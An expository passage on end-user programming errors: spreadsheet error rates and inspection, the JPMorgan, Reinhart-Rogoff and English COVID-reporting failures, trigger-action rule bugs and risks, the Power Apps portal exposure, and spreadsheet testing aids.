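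Error rates from finished spreadsheets also don't show when a correct formula became wrong. If a formula adds up rows 2 to 7 and a user inserts a new row directly above row 2, the user may expect the total to include it. The program moves the range down by one row, so the total leaves out the new entry. For *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to write formulas in Google Sheets and then rearrange the tables. The tasks were designed around five ways formulas can go wrong. For four of these, between 30% and 83% of the people who could have made the error left it in their finished work. Ten of the 12 added a column of project marks to a gradebook and did not notice that the existing project average ignored it. These percentages are not comparable with 3.9%, because the tasks led people to places where errors are likely, but they do show that people often fail to recheck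 a formula that used to be right.

### Are programmers any more accurate?

Panko argues that spreadsheet users make errors about as often as professional programmers do. His evidence on programmers comes from four large collections of industrial code inspections, in which colleagues read new code to look for errors. The rates ranged from 1.9 errors per hundred lines, in more than 6,000 inspections reported by Weller, to 3.7, in 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. The 3.9% error rate for spreadsheet cells is just above this range.

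This comparison makes sense only if both sets of figures describe the same stage of work. Broadly they do, because in both cases the author considers the work done and nobody else has tested it. Programmers usually inspect a module, a small part of a program, after its author has written it and before most of the testing. The spreadsheets in the experiments were about the size of a module, and participants handed them in when they thought they had finished.

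The comparison is inexact in other ways. Inspection teams find only about 60% to 80% of the errors in a module, so the true rates for programmers would be between 2.4% and 6.2%. The spreadsheet experimenters knew the right answers and could find every error. The programmers were also working on real software, while the spreadsheet users were solving short, fully specified problems, and a line of code takes a different amount of work from a cell. The data support the claim that the two groups' error rates are of the same order of magnitude, but not that the groups are equally accurate.

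Software and spreadsheet development differ much more at the later stage of finding and removing errors. According to Panko, software developers remove roughly 90% of their errors before delivery, leaving errors in about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. Auditors find about as many errors per cell in working spreadsheets as inspectors find per line in untested code. In 84 software projects at 27 organisations, testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources. A later report on Microsoft put testing at 40% to 60% of working time. In the impact study by Powell and colleagues, most developers of the audited spreadsheets did no testing as such.

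If the comparison holds, the difference lies mainly in inspection and testing, not in the people. One experiment weakly supports this. Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to undergraduates, to business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and to business students with at least 250 hours of it, and found no statistically significant difference in error rates. But the experienced group had only 17 people, too few to rule out a real difference, and its error rate was 1.1%, half that of the others. Panko also cites research from other fields in which novices make about twice as many errors as experienced people.

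Training and careful working habits can also make a considerable difference. One of the five organisations in the impact study was a small consulting company with highly educated employees and what the researchers called "a culture that demands excellence". The auditors found no errors in its five spreadsheets. Most people are much less accurate, and doubling an author's accuracy would still leave far more errors than software companies accept after testing.

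### How much inspection catches

Panko recommends inspection most strongly as a remedy, but it works only moderately well when one person does it. In his own experiment, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the errors, while teams of three found 83%. Across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, the average detection rate was 60%.

If three people each had an independent 63% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch about 95% of errors. The teams caught only 83%, which suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors. Powell and colleagues note in the protocol paper that the groups mostly pooled what their members had already found alone. The extra people helped most with the errors that were hardest to find.

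The table combines these detection rates with the formula to show what inspection could achieve. It assumes that errors are independent and that correcting one never introduces another, so its estimates of correction are optimistic.

| Stage | Error rate | Chance of at least one error in 25 cells | In 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| After one person's inspection | 1.4% | 30% | 77% |
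| After inspection by a team of three | 0.7% | 15% | 49% |
| At the rate of errors per line in tested software | 0.2% | 5% | 18% |

Seeing a spreadsheet's formulas does not always help people find its errors. Galletta and colleagues planted errors in a spreadsheet and showed it to people either with its formulas or with only the resulting numbers. Both groups found about half of the errors. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people with accounting expertise found more errors than others, while people with spreadsheet expertise only found them faster. These results are mildly encouraging for non-experts who cannot read code, although the spreadsheets were simple and the planted errors may have been visible in the numbers.

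Spreadsheet users seldom inspect their work this thoroughly, partly because they expect to find few errors. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, developers estimated the chance that the spreadsheet they had just built contained an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the developers had made at least one error. When the researchers told the class this result and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

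Panko's explanation is that people judge their accuracy by the errors they notice. Each error they fix makes them feel careful, and they don't know about the ones they miss. The usual check makes this worse. Many people look over the results, and if nothing seems unreasonable, they conclude that the spreadsheet is correct. But this check wouldn't catch a mix-up between 24 and 48 hours of labour, because both seem reasonable.

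The same developers often believe they have tested thoroughly. In one unpublished study that Panko describes, they said their spreadsheets could hardly contain errors because they had spent "so much time" on testing. When asked whether this came to 20% to 40% of their development time, they typically replied that that much would be crazy.

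## Three spreadsheet failures and how they came to light

Most of the developers who underestimated their errors were doing exercises with nothing at stake. A large bank, two leading economists and a national health agency made similar mistakes in work that other people relied on.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the chief investment office of the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The office measured its exposure with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. Early that year it had adopted a new VaR model, which ran in spreadsheets.

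A task force set up by the bank reported on the loss in January 2013 and described a mistake in one of these spreadsheets. The model needed the relative change in hazard rates, which measure how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The task force considered this the most significant of several further errors in the model, according to a passage quoted by Dear Analyst, a podcast about spreadsheets.

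The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so each change came out at half its proper size. If a rate goes from 90 to 110, dividing the difference of 20 by the average of 100 gives a change of 20%, but dividing it by the sum of 200 gives 10%. VaR depends on how much such rates move, so understating the changes lowered it, as Treasury & Risk (2013) reported. The model combined these rates with other inputs, so the error didn't necessarily halve the office's total VaR.

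The modeller was a quantitative analyst, but he had never built a VaR model before. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of a US Senate subcommittee's investigation, adds that he worked for the traders rather than the risk managers, and was under pressure to finish quickly. He operated the model himself, and somebody had to upload trading data to it by hand every day. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model, although the subcommittee found that parts of it were untested.

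Traders, risk managers and senior executives all relied on the office's figures. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that chief executive Jamie Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told" about the losses. The losses themselves were the clearest sign of trouble. On 13 April 2012, when the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion, Dimon assured investors that press reports about the trades were a "tempest in a teapot", and the understated VaR gave nobody a reason to doubt him.

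The bank used the model from late January until May, and found the formula error only after deciding to abandon the model. The error was therefore in use for a few months at most, though the task force could not establish when it had entered the spreadsheet.

Dear Analyst greatly overstates the formula's role by calling this a "$6.2B Excel error". According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, the task force blamed a misguided plan to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets while keeping its profits, along with a series of management failures. (Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital regulators require a bank to hold.) The spreadsheet made the trades look less risky than they were, which may have allowed the positions to grow, but it is unknown how much smaller the loss would have been with a correct formula.

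Critics also questioned whether the bank should have investigated itself. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Fortune (2013) that the decision was "incomprehensible". Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, was also co-chief executive of the bank's corporate and investment bank, according to the witness list in the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013). The task force put most of the blame on strategy and management, although insiders might be tempted to blame a formula instead of a manager. The Senate subcommittee was at least as critical of the model as the task force was.

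### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by each country's ratio of public debt to GDP. They reported average growth of about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above 90%.

Politicians who wanted to cut public debt cited this result. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, report that US congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan called it "conclusive empirical evidence" that high public debt harms growth. George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited it too.

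Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figures. His teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, needed convincing. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Pollin first thought that a student who disagreed with eminent economists must be wrong, and he pushed him for about a month before accepting that Herndon was right.

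Reinhart and Rogoff had put historical data for each country on their website, but the data did not show exactly which series, years and methods they had used, so Herndon and his teachers asked for the working spreadsheet. They received it on 4 April 2013 and posted their critique 11 days later.

The formulas for average growth covered rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The same error excluded these countries from a second set of calculations, going back to 1790.

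The spreadsheet error left out five countries, but Belgium was the only one whose data it removed from the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Austria and Denmark never had that much debt after 1946. Australia and Canada did, but Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded those years. Belgium had 25 years of debt above 90%, with average growth of 2.6%.

Herndon and colleagues objected more strongly to two deliberate choices. One was to leave out data for Australia and Canada from 1946 to 1950 and for New Zealand from 1946 to 1949, when all three had high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff kept the data for the United States from the same postwar years, when its economy shrank in three years out of four.

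The other choice was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's growth across its high-debt years and then averaged the countries. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand was left with one, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Each country counted for one-seventh of the result. Herndon and colleagues instead gave every high-debt year in every country the same weight. They also found that somebody had copied New Zealand's −7.6% into the summary sheet as −7.9%.

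They then recalculated average growth above 90% with each combination of these departures from their own method:

| Departures from Herndon and colleagues' method | Average growth, debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Range slip | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Weighting by country | 1.9% |
| Range slip and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Range slip and weighting by country | 1.4% |
| Omitted years and weighting by country | 0.3% |
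| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

The slip lowers the figure by between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points of the total 2.3-point difference, depending on what it is combined with. The omitted years and the weighting each have a small effect, but together they have a large one because they let New Zealand's single bad year pull down the whole average. With only their deliberate choices, Reinhart and Rogoff would have reported growth of 0.3% above the threshold and 3.0% in the group just below it, which is still a dramatic drop. The World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error", but the error only explains why the figure was slightly below zero rather than slightly above it.

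Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet errors and published corrections on 5 May 2013. They replied that they had always emphasised medians, which are less sensitive to extreme years than averages are, but the range error had distorted the medians too. Published median growth was 2.9% for debt of 60% to 90% of GDP and 1.6% for debt above 90%. In their correction, which kept their weighting by country, the figures were 2.9% and 2.5%. They also accepted that there was no clear threshold beyond which growth falls sharply.

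Reinhart and Rogoff stood by the weighting and called the accusation that it was unconventional "itself unconventional". Herndon and colleagues did not accept this as a defence, but they suggested a possible one. Growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 years from one country may contain less information than 19 independent observations. The weighting was thus a questionable choice about what to calculate, whereas the range slip was a failure to calculate what Reinhart and Rogoff intended. Looking at the formula could confirm the slip but not settle which weighting was better.

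The fault went unnoticed for about three years, although the paper contained a small inconsistency. A bar chart showed growth of roughly 3.4% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, while an appendix gave 2.8%. The discrepancy did not identify the error, but it was a reason to ask how the numbers were calculated.

### England's unreported COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, the NHS Test and Trace service asked people in England who had tested positive for COVID-19 whom they had recently met, then told those contacts to isolate. It depended on Public Health England (PHE), a government agency, for the laboratory results, which PHE passed on through an automated process that used Excel files.

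Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, attribute what happened next to the old XLS file format, which holds at most 65,536 rows. When a file reached that limit, the remaining cases were left out. A BBC report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020) says PHE's developers had chosen this format, although Excel can handle more than a million rows. UKAuthority reported that PHE confirmed some files had exceeded a maximum size, but the government said these files had failed to load and denied that the old format was the cause. Under either explanation, the process worked until the number of tests grew too large for it.

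Professional developers had built this process for other people to use, so it was not end-user programming. Digital Health reported that health secretary Matt Hancock told Parliament it was a "legacy system" and that a decision to replace it had already been made in July.

The fault delayed the reporting of 15,841 COVID-19 cases from between 25 September and 2 October, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*. PHE discovered it overnight on 2 October. Haroona Irshad-Franklin, who had been in charge of tracing operations, told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that about three-quarters of the cases were from the last three days of that period (*Witness Statement of Haroona Irshad-Franklin*, 2025). The people who tested positive received their results as usual, but their contacts, potentially around 50,000 people (Medical Xpress, 2020),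 did not hear from the tracers on time.

The monitoring system did not detect the missing cases, Irshad-Franklin says. The published totals did little to reveal the error because they were too low but still plausible. In the week before the discovery, England reported an average of 4,853 new cases a day, with a high of 5,599. Once PHE added the backlog, the totals jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October. Comparing the number of positive results that laboratories sent with the number that reached the tracers would have revealed the gap without any knowledge of file formats.

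Fetzer and Graeber used the accident to estimate how well contact tracing works. By chance, some areas had more delayed cases than others, so they compared later infections and deaths across 315 local areas. The delay was associated with an estimated 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, because infections spread between areas and do not grow in proportion to their causes. The abstract of the version published in 2021, which appears with their *Non-Technical Summary*, instead reports that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than delayed tracing.

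Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, reached a very different conclusion by following individual people. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing finished three days later on average in the delayed group. After adjusting for differences such as age and region, 7.5% of the delayed group's reported contacts became infected, compared with 7.7% of the other group's. The delay did seem to matter one step further along the chain for people outside the infected person's household, of whom 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. There was no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

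Findlater and colleagues recorded ten deaths within 28 days of a positive test among the 34,047 people whom the delayed cases had named as contacts. If the delay caused about 1,500 deaths, nearly all must have occurred further along the chains of infection or among contacts whom nobody named. That is possible, because an infection can lead to many others within six weeks, and the tracers completed their work for only about half the contacts. But the researchers also argue that the earlier study identified the affected cases less accurately, using test dates from 20 to 27 September, and that infections were already rising faster in some regions.

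In *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) rate Findlater and colleagues' study as high quality and its result as "not suggestive" of a protective effect from tracing. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over PHE's work, commissioned the review and employed several of Findlater's team, so neither the review nor the study is fully independent. The delay probably caused some additional infections outside households. Whether it caused many deaths is unresolved, so the figure of 1,500 is best treated as a disputed estimate.

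### Why people missed the faults and how they found them

Lack of expertise doesn't explain these failures. JPMorgan's modeller knew what he wanted to divide by, Reinhart and Rogoff knew that Belgium belonged in their sample, and PHE's developers were professionals. In each case colleagues or readers also had a chance to notice that something was wrong. The bank's reviewers approved the model, and when Herndon and colleagues searched for works by other people that mentioned "Growth in a Time of Debt", they found more than 500 results. Most of those readers had never seen the spreadsheet and had no particular reason to ask for it. The wrong numbers were all believable, as they were in the experiments.

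Once somebody was suspicious, being able to open the file helped a great deal. Until Herndon received the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, he knew only that his numbers did not match the published ones. With the file, he could see where the range ended, list the missing countries and measure the effect of each choice separately. He needed to understand economics and simple spreadsheet formulas, but not software engineering. The mistake at JPMorgan was also visible to anyone who read the formula and knew what it was for. In England, every formula could be correct while thousands of rows were missing, so the clue was in the data.

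But access to the spreadsheet was not enough to expose the error. Reinhart and Rogoff had the file for three years without noticing it. Herndon had a reason to look because he kept failing to reproduce a number they had published.

Someone who gets a program from an AI system can usually open the code too, but a non-expert may not be able to read it. Suppose Reinhart and Rogoff had sent Herndon their data with a program he couldn't read. He could still have calculated the average himself, then removed countries until he got closer to −0.1%. But leaving out Belgium alone would not have produced that figure. He would also have had to guess which years were omitted, how the average was weighted, and that somebody had copied −7.6 as −7.9.

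## If-then rules and low-code apps connected to the internet

Herndon could find the missing countries because he could read a spreadsheet formula. If-then rules are even easier to read, since the whole program is often one sentence of ordinary English. The best-known service for making them is IFTTT, short for "If This Then That". The user picks a trigger from one device or online service and an action from another, then fills in details such as a phone number or a temperature. One rule might turn on the lights when the user gets home, and another might post to Twitter when a step counter reaches 10,000. Researchers call this trigger-action programming.

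If-then rules suit much of what people want. The Brown CS Blog (2014) describes a survey in which 78% of the tasks people suggested needed only one trigger and one action. The researchers then asked workers on the website Mechanical Turk to build rules with two test interfaces, one of which allowed several triggers and actions. The workers were able to build rules with both.

A wrong number in a spreadsheet usually does no harm until somebody relies on it. An if-then rule runs automatically, so a mistake in one can open a window or publish a photograph while its author isn't paying attention.

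### Events and states

A trigger can be an event or a state. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (2019), define an event as instantaneous, such as a door opening, and a state as a condition that holds for a period of time, such as the door being open. Everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish them, so "When it rains, close the window" could mean closing it once, when the rain starts (an event), or keeping it closed for as long as it is raining (a state).

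The difference matters more when a rule combines triggers. Palekar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants an email whenever she is on time for work, and writes "If I arrive at work and it is 9am". If the system treats both parts as events, she gets the email only when she arrives at exactly nine. If a rule instead combines two states, such as sending a message when the door is open and the light is on, it is unclear whether the message should go out once or repeatedly for as long as both are true.

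Actions also differ in how long they last. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes instantaneous actions, such as sending an email; extended actions, such as brewing a pot of coffee, which finish by themselves; and sustained actions, such as switching on a light, which last until something reverses them. A person who writes "if it is dark, turn on the light" may expect the light to go off in the morning, but the rule contains no instruction to turn it off.

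### A window that opens in the rain

Suppose someone with a motorised window writes two rules:

- If it starts raining, close the window.
- If the room gets warmer than 25°C, open the window.

Both are sensible, and neither contains a mistake that a reader could point to. On a warm, wet afternoon they might work like this:

| Time | What happens | Rule that runs | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | The room is at 23°C | None | Open |
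| 2.10 | Rain starts | First | Closes |
| 2.50 | The closed room passes 25°C | Second | Opens |
| 2.50 to 4.00 | Rain continues | None | Open, with rain coming in |

The first rule does not run again at 2.50 because the rain started forty minutes earlier. Its author was thinking of a state, the window staying closed while it rains, but wrote a rule about an event, the rain starting. The first rule also helped trigger the second, because closing the window warmed the room.

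The obvious repair is to add a condition to the second rule, so that the window opens only if it isn't raining, but this creates another fault. The room passes 25°C at 2.50, while it is raining, so the window stays closed. It is still closed after the rain stops at four o'clock, even though the room is at 27°C, because the rule runs only when the temperature rises past 25°C, and that can't happen again until the room has cooled. The author needs a third rule, which opens the window when the rain stops if the room is still hot. Even then, no rule closes a window that somebody opens by hand during a shower.

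When Palekar and colleagues examined IFTTT in January 2019, ordinary users could not have written the repaired rule because the service did not let them combine triggers. This limit prevented some confusing rules but also useful ones.

The second rule resembles one that IFTTT users had published for others to copy, "if it gets too hot, then open the window", which Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues found in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017). They also looked for chains, in which one rule sets off another, either directly or through a physical effect such as heat. They did not know which rules each person used, so they simulated users by drawing rules from the published collection. Simulated users with 30 rules had between one and two chains on average. That is probably too high, since the researchers assumed that any switched power socket might affect the temperature.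 IFTTT gave users no way to see any chains among their rules.

### How people read and write the rules

Huang and Cakmak tested the distinction between events and states in two user studies. In one, people interpreted the same kinds of existing rules inconsistently. In the other, people made errors when they tried to create rules from a description of some desired behaviour. Together, the results suggest that careless writing isn't the only problem, because people also disagreed about rules they only had to read.

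Brackenbury and colleagues, in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), looked more closely at how people read rules. They identified ten classes of bug, related to control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They then showed 153 people online a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained one of the bugs, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the classes, people found it harder to predict the behaviour of a rule with a bug. The participants could see every rule and did not have to write any. Unlike people at home, they could not live with a rule for a week and see what happened. But some faults, like the one in the window example, appear only in particular weather.

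People also leave triggers out. *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) describes a tool that uses a rule's action to work out which triggers the rule needs. Of the 96 rules it was tested on, all written by users of the open-source home automation system openHAB, 80% had too few triggers. Palekar and colleagues describe openHAB as a system for technically skilled people, so non-experts might have done worse. However, the 80% figure depends on the tool's definition of correct behaviour, which may differ from the rule writer's.

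Software can catch only some of these errors. Palekar and colleagues collected nine classes of error from earlier research and checked whether eight commercial services prevented them. None prevented all nine. Two services, Stringify and SmartRules, blocked rules that joined two events or mixed up states, since such rules make little logical sense. No service could detect a missing trigger. A rule that turns off the porch light at 11pm is logical, and only its author knows that she wanted the light left on when she was out late.

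Better wording helps people somewhat in telling events from states. In a doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand these rules, Andrao found that Italian speakers preferred the words for "if" and "when" but used them for both. "As soon as" made events clearer, and "while" or "as long as" made states clearer. An article from the same research, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro's *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), still describes confusion between the two as common among non-programmers. Explanation can also help. In an experiment by Zancanaro and colleagues (2022), people got better at spotting rules that would not do what was wanted after they read how the system evaluates rules.

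Another approach is to let people state the result they want and have software work out the rules. The person with the window could then write that it must never be open while it is raining. AutoTap, a system summarised in the US National Science Foundation's repository, turns statements like this into rules and repairs existing ones. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with it than when they wrote rules themselves. But stating the result can also be hard. In a survey summarised in the same repository, 447 people tried to write policies for smart homes. The share who wrote an appropriate policy ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the scenario.

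An AI system that accepts free wording has to resolve the same ambiguity. In a study published in 2024, Andrao and colleagues gave ChatGPT ambiguous home-automation rules and asked for working code. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities but left most of them unaddressed in the code. It settled others arbitrarily, often without involving the user. Newer models may well handle more of these cases, but "when it rains" will still have two meanings.

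### Rules that leak information or let strangers in

A rule can also do exactly what its author intended and still cause harm. In one of Surbatovich and colleagues' examples, a traveller sets up a rule that uploads every photograph from her phone to the photo-sharing site Flickr. After the trip she forgets about the rule and photographs her passport, and the rule publishes the picture. Somebody could also exploit the rule for hot rooms by switching off the air conditioning at a fuse box outside the house and waiting for the window to open.

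To estimate how common such risks are, the researchers labelled every trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. They counted a secrecy violation when a rule passed information to people who could not otherwise have seen it, as with the passport. They counted an integrity violation when somebody less trusted could set off an action that only more trusted people should control, as with the window. Of 19,323 different published rules, 9,637 (49.9%) had at least one possible violation. The share was 37.0% when they counted only rules that had a violation under every plausible labelling. Widely copied rules were as likely to have violations as obscure ones.

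A violation in this sense is not necessarily a danger. Two researchers examined 200 of the flagged rules and could not think of a realistic harm for a little over a third, such as one that added a line to a text file whenever a switch turned off. If the sample is typical, roughly a third of all the published rules could do some harm, most often by embarrassing the user or revealing personal information. Also, many people who post their step counts online presumably want others to see them.

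Several of the same researchers later studied rules that people had actually installed. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected 732 rules from 28 users and asked about the circumstances, such as who could open a shared folder. Automated analysis again flagged more than half of the rules (about 57%). But when the researchers considered each rule in context, they found that only just over 3% could lead to harm through leaked information, and 8.6% posed a serious risk of letting someone else control the user's devices or accounts.

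These percentages are far lower than 50% and are better evidence of the danger to a typical user. Participants still averaged two or three risky rules each, out of 26. The sample was small and came from home-automation forums, whose members probably know more than most users. Most participants were unconcerned about the risks even after the researchers explained them.

Cobb and colleagues also found that many rules monitored family, friends or neighbours who came near the user's devices, possibly without their knowledge. The automated analysis had missed this problem. A rule that records every opening of the front door may be harmless to the user, but visitors have not agreed to it and cannot read it.

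### The Power Apps portals

Low-code tools let people assemble a whole application from forms, lists and settings, with little programming. The portals feature of one such tool, Microsoft's Power Apps, published these applications as public websites. On 24 May 2021, an analyst at the cybersecurity company UpGuard found a portal from which anyone could fetch personal information without logging in. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company then searched for others and found over a thousand openly readable lists on a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organisations that they were exposing personal information. In total, the portals had exposed 38 million records.

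Fewer than 38 million people were affected, because some appeared in more than one record. In the US state of Indiana, for example, two lists held 1,087,240 records about 749,618 people. Some of the information was sensitive. The haulage company J.B. Hunt exposed more than 250,000 numbers in the format of US Social Security numbers, along with the names of people who had taken drug tests. Denton County in Texas exposed 632,171 records of vaccination appointments.

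Data can also be exposed without criminals taking it. Indiana obtained access logs from Microsoft and confirmed that only UpGuard had downloaded its records. Customers could not see these logs themselves, so an organisation that did not ask Microsoft had no way to check.

The portals' builders worked with settings on a screen. A portal stored its records in tables and displayed them through lists. On the "OData Feed" tab, the builder could switch on a feed that let other programs fetch a list's records. The "General" tab had an option called "Enable Table Permissions", which was off by default. If the builder switched on the feed and left table permissions off, anyone on the internet could read the list.

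Tables blocked anonymous visitors by default, but a list did not apply its table's permissions until someone turned on that option for the list. Even a careful builder could therefore restrict a table, see the restriction on the screen, and still publish every record in it by mistake.

Using the website would not have revealed the mistake. Someone booking a vaccination saw a form and some available times, as the builder intended. The feed was at a separate address, which a visitor could reach by adding "_odata" to the end of the portal's address. The rowing club's treasurer has the same problem with her members' page.

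### Why technical staff missed it

Microsoft's documentation warned builders that a feed without table permissions was public, and UpGuard considered it accurate. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the problem. Microsoft's own staff missed it too, and one of the company's portals exposed 332,000 records of people on its global payroll, including their email addresses and employee numbers.

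UpGuard presumes that reviewers overlooked the setting because nobody had publicised it as a security risk. The product's purpose probably also made the mistake harder to recognise. Microsoft advertised anonymous access as a feature, and a vaccination website should allow it for appointment times but not for patients' names. To tell whether an open feed was a mistake, a reviewer had to know what each list contained and who ought to see it.

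Some builders may not have chosen the lists themselves. UpGuard found a list called "msemr_appointmentemrset" in four separate portals, and took this as a sign that the portals were built from the same ready-made Microsoft design. Starting from such a design saves a lot of work, but the builder also gets lists and settings that she never had to think about. The same is true of someone who asks an AI system for a web application.

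### Changing the default

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Microsoft closed the case five days later, having decided that the behaviour was "by design". UpGuard agreed that this was not strictly a software vulnerability, since the portals worked as documented. But it argued that the exposures would continue if they were blamed on customers, and that changing the product would prevent many of them.

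Microsoft later told Healthcare IT News that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). Microsoft also said that its main design tool already had strong privacy settings by default and that it was working on the others. Until August, the data was readable without a password by default (SiliconANGLE, 2021), but only in lists whose feed the builder had switched on. The exposure therefore had two causes, the default setting and the builder switching on the feed.

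Microsoft nevertheless changed the default, so that new portals would have table permissions switched on from the start. It also introduced a tool to find lists that anonymous visitors could read. The company alerted its government customers, and by the end of July several of their lists were no longer public. *SoK: The Design Paradigm of Safe and Secure Defaults* (2024), a research review, traces the idea of secure defaults to the mid-1970s.

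Under the old default, a builder who forgot about permissions had a working website with public data, so nothing prompted her to look again. With the new default, the same mistake blocks visitors who should see a list, and somebody soon complains. The builder is no more skilled than before, but she now learns of her mistake and can fix it before it hurts anyone.

UpGuard predicted that the change would greatly reduce the risk, but the new default applied only to new portals, so the owners of older ones had to find and correct their own settings. Exposures continued on Power Pages, the successor to Power Apps portals. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, a security researcher reports finding several million sensitive records open to the public internet during authorised testing alone. Power Pages had built-in controls over who could see what data, but customers could still misconfigure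 them. A safe default protects a builder who never thinks about permissions, but it does less for one whose page is blank, because the quickest way to make the records appear may be to let everyone read them.

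## Spreadsheet tools that helped users test

From the late 1990s, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues, mostly at Oregon State University, tried to give people with no programming background some of the protection that professionals get from testing. They called their research programme end-user software engineering. Their experiments are the best evidence from older research that non-experts can test a program, provided the tool does part of the work.

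According to *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004), a testing tool for spreadsheet users had to require little training, because they see the computer only as a means to an end and won't study the theory of testing. It had to work on unfinished spreadsheets, because users build them bit by bit, and without a written specification, because users rarely write one. It also had to show overconfident users that something remained to be tested.

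### Ticks and coloured borders

The group named its method What You See Is What You Test (WYSIWYT) and built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet whose cells have names and can be placed anywhere on the screen. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes how the method works.

Every cell whose formula refers to other cells starts with a red border, which means untested. When the user judges a cell's value right for the current inputs, she ticks a box in the corner of the cell. The system works out which links between cells produced that value. A link connects the place where a cell gets its value to a place where a formula uses it. The tick also counts as a test of links further back in the calculation, so ticking a total tests the subtotals that feed into it. As ticks cover more of a cell's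 links, its border changes from red through purple to blue. The group chose to track links because many spreadsheet errors are references to the wrong cell.

Suppose the rowing club's treasurer decides to add a late charge to balances more than 30 days overdue. In a cell named Owed, she writes:

IF(DaysLate > 30, Balance + LateCharge, Balance)

This formula has five links, because the system counts the use of DaysLate separately for each outcome of the condition. She looks at a member who is 10 days late with a balance of £100, sees £100 in the Owed cell, and ticks it. Then she types 45 for the days late, sees £110, and ticks again.

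| Link into the Owed formula | After the tick at 10 days | After the tick at 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| DaysLate, when the condition is false | Covered | Covered |
| Balance, when the condition is false | Covered | Covered |
| DaysLate, when the condition is true | Untested | Covered |
| Balance, when the condition is true | Untested | Covered |
| LateCharge, when the condition is true | Untested | Covered |

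After the first tick the border is purple, because she has covered only two of the five links and the late charge has not affected any value she has judged. In an ordinary spreadsheet she would see a correct £100 and might well stop testing. If she later edits the formula, the system marks the affected links as untested and the border becomes less blue.

In a larger spreadsheet, users may be unable to think of inputs that reach an untested link. A button called Help Me Test searches for them, and the user then judges the result. *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, by Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, cites performance experiments in which the button found suitable inputs in less than four seconds about 90% of the time. Some links cannot be reached with any inputs, and no procedure can identify all of these in every spreadsheet, so even a careful user may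 never get every border to turn blue.

### What the experiments found

By May 2004 the group had run about two dozen studies, according to Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*. Four of them compared people with and without a particular aid.

| Task and year | Participants | Aid | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, 1999 | Computer science students | Ticks and borders | Covered more links, with fewer redundant tests |
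| Changing a spreadsheet, 2000 | End users | Ticks and borders | Made more correct changes and tested more |
| Changing a spreadsheet, 2002 | 12 people | Help Me Test | Did much better at the task |
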